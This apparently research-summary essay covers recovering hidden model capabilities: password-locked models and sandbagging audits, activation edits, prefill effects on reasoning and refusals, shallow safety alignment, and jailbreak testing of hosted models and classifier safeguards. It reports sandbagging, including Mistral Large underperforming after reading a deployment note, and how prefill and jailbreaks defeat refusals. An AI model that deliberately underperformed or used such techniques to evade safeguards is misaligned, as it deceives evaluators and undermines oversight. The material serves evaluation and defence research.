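Preference training makes a model's probabilities more extreme, which could worsen its predictions even if it still ranked the possible next tokens correctly. Li and colleagues found that the ranking also got worse in Llama 2. They had the models predict the last word of story passages and counted the wrong guesses ranked above the right one. The average rose from 7.6 in the base version to 10.0 in the chat version of the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 6.2 to 8.6 in the 70-billion-parameter model.

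*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a rule of thumb that poorer prediction of ordinary text is a sign of forgetting, not suppression. Li and colleagues are more cautious, claiming only that the ability is not trivial to recover. They did not test how much more training recovering it would take, and the models are now old.

They also suggest why the loss might be hard to reverse. Making its own later text predictable helps a model write long, coherent answers, but predicting arbitrary text well requires assigning some probability to every plausible continuation. When they sampled 100 replies to the same prompt from a preference-trained model, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in 60 of them on average. If this explanation is right, restoring the ability to predict arbitrary text could remove some of the behavior that makes the model a good assistant.

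### Prompts that depend on access to the weights

An unusual prompt may still work when an ordinary one fails. In *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained several open-weight models on one task after another until the models did badly on the earlier ones. For example, when asked whether one sentence followed from another, a model answered "Health and Wellness", a label from a different task.

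For each of several tasks, the researchers sampled 100 questions that a model had answered correctly before the later training and incorrectly after it. When they added a string of meaningless text to the end of each question, the models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, with no change to their weights. The old score on these questions was 100% and the suppressed score was 0%, so R was above 0.9.

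A user with prompt-only access could have sent those suffixes but could not have found them the same way, because Sun and colleagues used the model's gradients, which normally requires access to its weights. They also fitted each suffix to a single question and needed a known target for it, either the correct answer or the opening of an explanation written by the same model before it forgot or by a stronger one. The suffixes are therefore of little use for getting answers, since only someone who already knows the answer would have a target.

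Because the search was aimed at the correct answer, its success is also weaker evidence that the models still had the skill. These tasks have only a few possible answers, so the search might find a suffix that produces the correct one even if the model can no longer work it out. Running the same search with a wrong answer as the target would show how easily a suffix can produce any answer.

In a simpler test, which gave more modest results, the researchers supplied the first part of a correct explanation and let the model finish it. Given the first fifth, which revealed little about the answer, the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters recovered part of their old performance. The four models tested needed 40% to 80% of the explanation to return consistently to their old level on two of the tasks, and that much text included part of the solution.

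### Which losses a prompt can reach

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, offer an explanation for why a little training can restore so much. They worked with small models whose abilities they knew exactly. In one test, they took a model that could count one letter in a string and fine-tuned it to count another. The two counts always differed by the same number in the training strings, so the model could get the right answer by keeping its old count and adding that number. They call a thin addition like this a wrapper. In their tests, removing a few weights or neurons could uncover the old ability, and a few updates of further training revived it.

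Large language models are far more complicated, but a wrapper would explain both results in Goedel Prover. If the specialized training changed how the model responds to a request to use a tool, rewording the request might make no difference, while a little training could undo the change. This is compatible with Sun and colleagues' finding that their models' incorrect reasoning on the earlier tasks generally depended less on the instruction than their correct reasoning did.

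An instruction can restore a skill when post-training has changed only the model's default behavior, as with GPT-5's restraint, because the model still responds to the request. When post-training has broken the habit of using the skill on request, an instruction may do nothing. Writing the start of the reply for the model helps if it just no longer starts reasoning on its own, but Goedel Prover's tool calls and the reasoning of Sheikh's damaged model recovered fully or almost fully only with training. If the skill itself is damaged, as next-token prediction may be, even further training may restore only part of it.

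The first half of the claim is therefore too strong, even for skills whose suppression nobody was trying to protect. Restoring these skills took little training, though, and that training doesn't always require a copy of the weights. Sheikh ran the whole experiment through Tinker, a hosted training service. If a provider offers fine-tuning for the model, a customer with about a hundred good examples might recover a skill that no instruction brings back.

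These losses were side effects of training for something else, so it is hard to know what full recovery would look like. Researchers can measure recovery more precisely when they hide a skill on purpose.

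## Password-locked models: skills hidden on purpose

Researchers train a password-locked model to do a task well when the prompt contains a set password and badly when it doesn't. Entering the password shows how much skill is hidden, which nobody could say for certain with Goedel Prover. Researchers can then leave the password out and test whether another method reaches the same score. The score with the password is the reference score needed for R, and the score without it, before any other method is applied, is the suppressed score.

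In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced password-locked models to test methods that evaluators might use against sandbagging. A model is sandbagging when it performs below its ability on a test, whether through training, instruction or its own choice.

### How a lock works

Building a lock takes two sets of answers, one good and one bad. For a coding lock, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on GPT-4's solutions and used the fine-tuned model's answers as the good set. The bad set came from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that they had trained to imitate the good answers. They then trained the DeepSeek model on both sets, pairing the good answers with prompts that contained the password and the bad answers with prompts that did not. After this training, the DeepSeek model coded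 like Pythia unless the prompt contained the password.

They built similar locks for competition mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The MMLU prompts always included one correctly answered question, so the MMLU model also learned to answer badly after seeing a good example.

The password is a prompt, so anyone who knows it can recover the skill with prompt-only access. Greenblatt and colleagues consider a capability hidden from someone if that person knows no prompt that brings it out. Without the password, the hard part is finding a prompt that works or recovering the skill without one.

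### Unlocking with demonstrations

The main method was to fine-tune the locked model on correct answers, without the password. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration, repeated many times, was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single answer letter carries little information and is easy to memorize. On bug explanations, the model stayed well below its score with the password when it trained on reference explanations, but nearly matched that score when it trained on answers from the strong model it had learned to copy.

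Unlocking one area usually unlocked others. The researchers trained locked models on 512 demonstrations from one area, such as one level of mathematical difficulty, and tested them on all areas. This usually worked as well as training on a mixture of areas, even when each area had its own password, although the results on MMLU varied by subject. The models with several passwords were less well locked to begin with, so their result is less impressive. Demonstrations from a subject the lock had never covered did not help much.

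The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weaker model, Llama 7B, wrote them, the locked model became better than Llama but often stayed far below its score with the password, no matter how many demonstrations it was trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, so those tests might have missed some of its ability.

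An evaluator who has no good demonstrations but can recognize a correct answer can use reinforcement learning instead. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden skill in coding and bug explanation. It did much worse in mathematics, because a model imitating Pythia almost never solved a problem, which left almost no correct answers to reinforce.

All these methods require permission to train the model. A fine-tuning service that accepts example answers would be enough for the first, while the second needs one that also supports training on rewards.

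### Prompts against locks

Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect their locks against jailbreaks, and they warn that the models are a poor test of prompting. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on locked models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that the 2025 study found both prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden skills, but only fine-tuning worked for code generation.

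Hofstätter and colleagues also made a version that is harder to unlock, the circuit-broken model. They trained a password-locked model so that its internal states, as well as its answers, differed when the password was missing. This technique, circuit breaking, came from 2024 work by Zou and colleagues on making safety behavior harder to defeat.

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) retested the Mistral models from that study. The "base" and "instruct" versions started from Mistral's pretrained and instruction-tuned models, respectively. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

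| Method | Access needed | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | Prompt-only | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Opening words that promise the correct answer | Prefill | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | Fine-tuning service or weights | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
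| Fine-tuning all weights | Fine-tuning service or weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |

On the ordinary locks, five examples in the prompt beat fine-tuning by at least 18 points, so deliberately hiding a skill does not by itself prevent a prompt from recovering it. The comparison probably understates what fine-tuning can do, because the paper's main tests used only four demonstrations, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. When Le and colleagues fine-tuned eleven of their own locked models on school science questions, they recovered between 90% and 103% of the performance gap the locks had created. Still, weak fine-tuning would not explain why the prompts worked.

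After circuit breaking, however, five examples gave scores close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Prefill and fine-tuning still worked on the base version, but no method in the table got the instruct version above 34%.

### A blind test with ten models

Someone testing an unfamiliar model does not know whether it has a lock. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, recreated this situation in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared models, some of them locked, and a blue team had to identify the locked ones without knowing how the red team had made them.

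The teams played twice, with five models each time. In the practice game, the red team made only a minimal effort. The blue team caught one of the two locked models by reading its answers, became moderately suspicious of the other after trying different prompts, and did not accuse any of the three harmless ones.

The final game was much harder. Its two locked models, Cedar and Oak, were versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, trained to imitate the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, while Oak did so only on hacking exercises. Oak's "password" was a description of the available tools that used two-space indents instead of the usual four, which made it perform at full strength.

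The other three models were harmless but misleading. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was the small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked like a large model performing suspiciously badly.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could do anything except train the models or use their gradients. It judged only one of the five models correctly. It gave all three harmless models more than a 90% chance of sandbagging but gave Cedar, which was sandbagging, only 25%, writing that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It correctly judged that Oak was sandbagging, after prompts had raised Oak's hacking score by 8 points.

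Prompting had misled the team. The team had tried worked examples and 16 system prompts, including Bible verses, hoping that a locked model would improve by an unusually large amount, but Cedar improved less than Yew. Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, came closer. They gave Cedar high scores for deception on many tasks, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to act on the result.

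In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could train the models. It fine-tuned them on one correct answer, written by a Claude model, to a question from the test. This training raised Cedar's score above its password score on every task where it had been underperforming. The team now estimated a 96% chance that Cedar was sandbagging and cleared Maple, but its confidence about Oak fell below the threshold for a call to count as correct. The team's final score was two out of five.

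Taylor and colleagues later trained Oak on a hacking exercise, which the team had run out of time to do. One demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 points, while the password raises it by only 13, which gives R = 35 / 13 ≈ 2.7. More than half the gain must have come from something other than undoing the lock. Harmless models also improved. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on hard science questions. Training is therefore better at recovering a hidden skill than at showing that someone hid it. That may not matter to an evaluator who only needs to know what a model can do, but one who suspects a developer of cheating needs more evidence.

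The demonstrations also had to match the task in some cases. For Cedar, one science answer raised the hacking score by 17 points, much like the transfer between tasks that Greenblatt and colleagues saw. For Oak, demonstrations from other tasks barely raised the hacking score, so an evaluator who trains a model on a few convenient tasks and sees no jump in scores could miss a lock on the task that matters.

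The blue team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no hidden skill returned, and most test scores got worse. Earlier studies had recovered skills this way, often with training examples closer to the test.

### Changing the model from inside

Other researchers have looked for methods that need no correct answers. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) add small random numbers to a model's weights and retest it. The noise should make a model that isn't sandbagging worse, but in a sandbagging model it may disrupt the underperformance before it disrupts the skill. The evaluator needs permission to alter the weights but doesn't need to see them, so a developer could offer the test without handing over the model.

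On two locked models, the best noisy version scored 5 times and 3.1 times as high as the unaltered one. Ratios like these can exaggerate the effect, because a model that goes from 2% to 10% has improved fivefold but still fails the test. Noise did poorly in later studies. It recovered at most 3% of the gap in the eleven models that Le and colleagues locked. Taylor and colleagues found that noise raised Cedar's and Oak's scores by an average of 9% on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 4% where they weren't. That difference was too small and inconsistent to rely on.

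Le and colleagues had more success with a targeted edit. They recorded the model's internal states with and without the password and took the average difference between them as a direction, v. They then moved the state along that direction to the position it has when the model is unlocked. If h is the internal state at some layer and t is the unlocked position, the edited state is

h − (h · v)v + tv

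The second term removes the state's current position along v, and the third replaces it with the unlocked position. Editing up to five layers, without changing the weights, recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on all eleven models, which had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Two to five pairs of recordings were enough to find the direction v.

In one small Qwen model, accuracy stayed low until the edit had moved the internal state about 61% of the way from the locked position (−28) to the unlocked one (+68), then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero, a common way to switch off a feature, covers only 29% of that distance. In the 32-billion-parameter model, setting it to zero recovered 6% of the gap, while setting it to the unlocked position recovered 94%. Le and colleagues think this is why *The Elicitation Game* found that steering, which pushes the internal state in a chosen direction, didn't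 work. On that study's locked Mistral models, Le and colleagues' edit recovered 94% and 99% of the gap.

The edit requires access to the model's internal states, either through the weights or through an interface that exposes them. It also requires an example of the model behaving honestly. In these tests the researchers got one by entering the password, but an evaluator who knows the password doesn't need the edit. The example can come from a different subject. Using recordings from school science questions, the edit recovered about 90% of the gap on questions about hazardous biology and computer security. Without the password, recovery fell to about 28%.

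Niyigaba and colleagues avoided the problem by using a prefilled reply as the honest example. They compared how the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text, worked together in the two conditions. They then trained small adjustments to the heads that had changed most. This method scored 52.3% and 51.6% on the ordinary Mistral locks, no better overall than five examples in a prompt. But on the circuit-broken instruct model it scored 39.2%, higher than any score in the table above.

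Circuit breaking blocked the edit used by Le and colleagues. On a model they had circuit-broken themselves, the edit slightly lowered the score, and even fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap. With the password, the model scored within 4 points of the original, so the skill was still there. Their explanation is that later layers scramble the internal state again after every edit.

On the circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, the same edit appeared to recover 89% of the gap when the test looked only at which answer letter the model preferred. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the estimated real recovery was 35%. Attacks fitted to each input have beaten circuit breaking when it was used to protect refusals, so a stronger method may still unlock these models.

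### Sandbagging that a model adopts by itself

A password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model adopts for its own reasons. The lock can be a simple rule tied to one string of text, and the model practices the hidden skill during training, which may make the skill easier to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this concern with very small models. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover the skill as models locked later, though the number was still small.

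A model that understood its situation could also respond to the training. Taylor and colleagues describe how it might answer well when it suspects it is being trained and keep underperforming otherwise. Under reinforcement learning, it could avoid producing any good answers, leaving nothing to reward. But a model that has to decide when to underperform may reveal this in its written reasoning, whereas Cedar had no need to reason about it. Success on password-locked models doesn't show which of these effects would matter more.

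Tice and colleagues report one case closer to the real concern, in which a model underperformed without being told to. Mistral Large was told to do its best on mathematics problems, but its performance dropped after it came across a developer's note saying that a model that did too well would not be deployed. Adding noise then raised its score by a factor of 1.5, compared with less than 1.1 when the note warned against doing badly. This was a single measurement, and the researchers had made sure that the model read the note.

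### The access an evaluator needs

Worked examples are worth trying for an evaluator with prompt-only access, since they recovered the hidden skills in the ordinary password-locked Mistral models. If they fail, the evaluator still can't tell a weak model from one like Cedar. The blue team couldn't either, even with access to the weights and internal states.

Fine-tuning on correct answers to the same kind of task recovered hidden skills most reliably in these studies, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this when they test their own models for dangerous skills. An outside evaluator could do it through a fine-tuning service if the provider's screening allows demonstrations of a dangerous skill. Alternatively, the developer could run the training on examples the evaluator supplies.

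Evaluators may find it harder to get good demonstrations than to get access to the model. Perhaps no one can write demonstrations for open-ended research or for skills beyond those of human experts. A reasoning model may also do worse after copying another model's style. Without good demonstrations, evaluators would have to train with rewards, which worked less reliably even on simple locks.

These results also count against the claim's division between skills and safety behavior. Cedar's hidden skills did not return under any prompt the blue team tried, and the circuit-broken models resisted worked examples. Recovering those skills took at least the kind of access that, under the claim, only removing safety behavior should need, and even that recovered little from the circuit-broken instruct model. The access needed seems to depend more on how well the suppression was trained to withstand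 prompts than on whether it hides a skill or enforces a refusal.

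## Control over the first words of a reply

Prefilling, or writing the first words of the model's reply, recovered a suppressed skill in one circuit-broken model where five worked examples in the prompt had failed. Prefilling also affects refusals, so researchers can directly test the same access on both skills and safety behavior.

The opening matters because a model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on everything already in the reply. If x is the prompt, c the opening and y the rest of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

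p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

A user with prompt-only access can influence the opening c only by changing the prompt x. Prefill sets c directly, however unlikely the model was to begin that way. Like a prompt, prefill affects only one reply.

### Two tokens that bring out reasoning

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of every reply from two base models, Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 14 billion. For Olmo, these tokens were a paragraph break and a common conversational word, with no instruction and no hint about the problem.

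To find an opening, the researchers listed the 20 openings the model was most likely to produce on 30 training problems. They sampled 16 replies per problem with each opening and kept the opening whose replies most often agreed on the final answer, without checking whether the answers were right. They then compared each base model with a version trained directly from it by reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt.

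| Test | Olmo: base / fixed opening / reinforcement-trained | Qwen: base / fixed opening / reinforcement-trained |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 42.2 / 77.9 / 75.0 | 72.2 / 86.6 / 86.8 |
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 45.1 / 85.9 / 60.5 | 84.4 / 94.7 / 94.5 |
| AMC 23 (competition problems) | 30.9 / 59.5 / 66.2 | 46.1 / 72.1 / 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 12.0 / 23.3 / 35.2 | 10.1 / 30.0 / 26.6 |
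| HumanEval (programming) | 50.2 / 69.8 / 68.5 | 86.3 / 82.6 / 88.7 |

Measured against the reinforcement-trained model, the recovery share on MATH-500 is 1.09 for Olmo and 0.99 for Qwen. On AIME 2024, which has the hardest problems, Olmo's share is (23.3 − 12.0) / (35.2 − 12.0) ≈ 0.49, so the opening improved its score by about half as much as training did. Qwen's opening, chosen using mathematics problems, made it slightly worse at programming.

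Nothing had suppressed this skill, since neither base model had been through post-training. But Olmo could already reason well some of the time. Without the fixed opening, it solved 94.0% of the MATH-500 problems at least once in 16 attempts, so the opening mainly made a good attempt more likely.

Ordinary prompting did not have the same effect as a fixed opening. Olmo's prompt already included an instruction to solve the problem step by step. With a different prompt containing four worked examples, Olmo solved 38.8% of the problems, and adding a fixed opening to its reply raised that to 67.5%. The researchers searched less thoroughly for the best prompt than for the best opening, so a better prompt might narrow the difference.

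Reinforcement learning seems to have worked largely by making the same opening more common. The probability of Olmo's opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65, and that of Qwen's rose from 0.04 to 0.58. In a further test on Olmo, either the base model or the trained model started each reply, and the other finished it. The base model solved 77.7% of the problems when it continued the trained model's openings, slightly more than the trained model solved alone (75.1%). The trained model solved only 43.7% when it continued the base model's openings.

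The opening's effect came from the training data. The same word began 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples used late in Olmo's pretraining. Wang and colleagues replaced it with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model on 10 billion tokens. Starting a reply with a paragraph break and "Chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. The original word nearly doubled accuracy when inserted at the start of the first or second paragraph, but lowered it when inserted in the third to sixth.

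Other models gained much less. None of the openings tested on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 worked, and fully post-trained versions of Olmo changed by less than two points. The post-trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 improved from 87.3% to 93.5%, but only with its reasoning mode switched off. So for someone using a finished chat model, prefill is mostly a way to start reasoning that the model would otherwise skip.

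### How openings change refusals

Wang and colleagues also tested fixed openings on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones worded to resemble them. A separate model judged whether each reply was a refusal and whether it was harmful. Without a fixed opening, base Olmo refused 56.3% of the unsafe requests and 5.5% of the safe ones, and 27.3% of its replies to unsafe requests were harmful.

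The opening that had improved Olmo's mathematics also made its refusals more accurate. With it, the model refused 81.9% of unsafe requests and 4.2% of safe ones, and harmful replies fell to 0.2%. An apologetic opening made it refuse almost everything, including 89.1% of the safe requests. An opening that differed from the mathematical one only in spacing and punctuation raised harmful replies to 42.4%. The effect of an opening therefore depends more on the kind of document in which the model has seen those words than on what they mean.

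Only Olmo improved at both reasoning and refusing. In the Qwen base models, the openings that helped with mathematics also made the models more likely to comply with unsafe requests. A base model's refusals come from the text it was trained on, not from safety training meant to resist pressure, so the experiment can't show how well trained refusals would resist it.

### Why trained refusals depend on the opening

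The evidence on trained refusals comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which argues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment.

They measured this by comparing a safety-trained model with its base model, token by token. They took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. At each position k, they gave both models the same request and the same first k − 1 tokens of the answer, then compared the probabilities for the next token using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

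D(k) = Σ p_trained(v) × log [p_trained(v) / p_base(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. D is zero if the two models agree exactly and grows as they diverge. In an invented example with only two possible tokens, the base model gives the harmful token a probability of 0.9 and the trained model gives it 0.01, so D is about 2.2. Several tokens later, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.85, so D is about 0.01, and safety training by then has almost no effect on what the model writes.

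In both models tested, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Wang and colleagues similarly found that, for reasoning, the difference between the base and reinforcement-trained models peaked within the first two tokens. In these models, both kinds of training mainly changed how a reply begins.

A few words of refusal at the start of a reply were enough to make base models appear safe. Without them, base Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and base Gemma to 85.4%. When Qi and colleagues started the replies with the most effective refusal phrase they tried, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The URIAL prompt had used about a thousand tokens to make base models cautious.

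Supplying the start of a harmful answer had the reverse effect. The chat version of Llama 2 almost never answered these requests when it wrote the whole reply itself. When given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and when given 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%. An attacker must already know some of the harmful content to supply 40 tokens, but very little of it to supply 5.

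Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training leaves this gap because it contains almost no examples of recovering from a bad start. People who write example answers for training don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to refuse at once rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes it for continuing one. Making the first harmful token very unlikely makes the whole harmful answer unlikely, even if every later token would be likely once the first appeared.

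### Training refusals to go deeper

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues supplied the missing examples by training the Llama 2 chat model further on 256 sets of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time they trained it to refuse immediately, and half the time to break off and refuse after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also trained it on ordinary requests paired with its own earlier answers, which kept the rest of its behavior stable.

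| Attack | Harmful replies, original chat model | Harmful replies, after extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training reduced general usefulness only slightly. A judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before the training. But the prefill attacks closely resembled the new training examples, so they were the easiest test to pass. Attacks using optimized text, which the training had not included, still succeeded about half as often as before.

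Shallow safety training also helps explain why fine-tuning removes refusals so quickly. Qi and colleagues trained the original Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. The first few tokens changed most. The researchers then altered the training rule to hold those tokens near their old probabilities. The new rule multiplies each token's influence on training by

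w = 2 / (1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)

where p_old is the token's probability before fine-tuning, p_new is its current probability and β sets how tightly the rule holds it. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable. Qi and colleagues set β to 2 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 for all later ones. Once a token is ten times as probable as it was, its weight is about 0.02 under the tight setting and 0.89 under the loose one. (The first token had a β of 0.5.)

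With this rule, the same kind of harmful training produced harmful replies in 4.6% of cases, compared with 88.9% under standard training. The model could still learn ordinary tasks, though its score on grade-school mathematics rose to 37.4% rather than 41.7%. A provider could build the rule into its fine-tuning service, but someone who downloads the weights can train without it.

Later work has extended the effect of safety training further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared training in stages with standard direct preference optimization, a common form of preference training. Across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with standard training. The models trained in stages also resisted prefill better. Standard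 training still had some effect well past the opening, so "shallow" is a matter of degree.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal states still indicate that a text is harmful long after the model has started writing it. This signal is weak in the states for the text itself but becomes clear when someone inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, and it gets stronger as the harmful text grows longer. The provider of a hosted model could therefore use these states to check a reply partway through and stop a harmful prefilled reply, even if the model's refusals were shallow.

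### Which interfaces still allow it

Early interfaces let users write the first words of a reply. With a raw completion interface, the user sends a single text, which can include both the question and the start of the answer, and the model continues it. Anthropic's older interface worked this way. When Anthropic moved to separate messages, it still let users start the reply, a feature called prefilling. If the last message belonged to the assistant, the model continued from the end of that message. Anthropic's guide recommended prefilling and said that a few sentences could greatly improve a poor result. The feature did not work with extended thinking, the models' reasoning mode.

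Prefill lets developers write the first words of a model's reply. Anthropic withdrew it starting with Claude Opus 4.6. A changelog from the software company Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), describes the same limit on Claude models served through Amazon and Google. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, a prefilled request to Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 returns an error, and developers should put instructions in the system prompt instead. Neither the guide's entry nor the release note for Opus 4.6 gives a reason. Anthropic also retired the older models Opus 3, Sonnet 3.7, Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 3 between January and April 2026.

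Callers also can no longer change the temperature and related sampling settings on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Qi and colleagues varied these settings in one of their attacks. Anthropic's release notes give no reason for this restriction either.

OpenAI has been retiring its remaining raw completion models. In *Deprecations*, it scheduled gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, babbage-002 and davinci-002 for shutdown on September 28, 2026, and completion versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo for October 23. OpenAI cited reliability, a simpler choice of models and declining use as its reasons for retiring the first three.

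Prefill is still available on downloaded models and, according to LiteLLM's documentation, from DeepSeek and Mistral. But outside evaluators now need Anthropic's help to prefill a recent Claude model's reply, whether they want to recover a skill or test a refusal.

Withdrawing prefill leaves shallow safety training just as shallow. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the optimized text made a compliant opening more likely, so the model wrote one without prefill. Once someone has found such text, anyone who can send a prompt can use it, as with Sun and colleagues' suffixes.

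## Bypassing safeguards by prompt alone: three sets of tests on hosted models

A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets past a model's safeguards. One forbidden answer is rarely much use to an attacker, because a harmful project involves many questions. Testers therefore look mainly for universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain such as biological weapons. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body), the developer Anthropic, and the research nonprofit FAR.AI have looked for them in recent hosted models. Each sets its own threshold for "universal", so their results are only roughly comparable.

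### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says its testers found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they attacked. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The effort needed to bypass safeguards varied widely. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second's took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a newly developed attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. The comparison covers only two models, in one of the most heavily defended domains. It measured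 how often the models complied, but did not test whether a novice could have used their answers.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's testing, Xander Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across the latest models from different providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies calls time a rough measure because it depends on who is attacking and what they already know.

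In 2026, AISI also broke the cybersecurity safeguards of two OpenAI models. On GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The news report *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* adds that the work took six hours and that a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying OpenAI's fix.

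The next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had stronger safeguards, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for it in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

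AISI's testers had more than prompt-only access to GPT-5.6 Sol. They could read the conversation monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. An ordinary attacker sees only a reply or a block, and would probably have needed longer to develop the jailbreaks. The jailbreaks themselves were prompts, so using one may not have required the extra access.

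### How classifier safeguards work

To get past a classifier safeguard, an attacker has to make the model comply without triggering the classifier. The first version of Anthropic's classifier safeguard, from 2025, used one classifier for requests and another for replies. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules, which it calls a constitution. The version in the original paper added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

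*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic made the system cheaper to run and harder to evade. Anthropic first replaced the separate request and reply classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request while the model is still writing. It can catch harm that neither text reveals alone, but it cost 50% more to run than the two it replaced.

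To reduce computation, the researchers split the work into two stages. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes about 10% to a larger one, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm in the first stage only leads to a second check, so the small classifier can be very sensitive without causing many legitimate requests to be refused. Together with more efficient software and updated models, this cut the computation needed by a factor of 5.4.

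The final version uses a probe as its first stage. Like the probes that the blue team tried on Cedar, it reads the model's internal states. At each token, it estimates the probability of harm as

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the internal state, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The model has already computed h in order to write its reply, so the probe adds almost no cost. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe, compared with about 8 billion for running a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. During training they average the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word does not make a whole conversation look harmful.

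The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines their raw scores, called z:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

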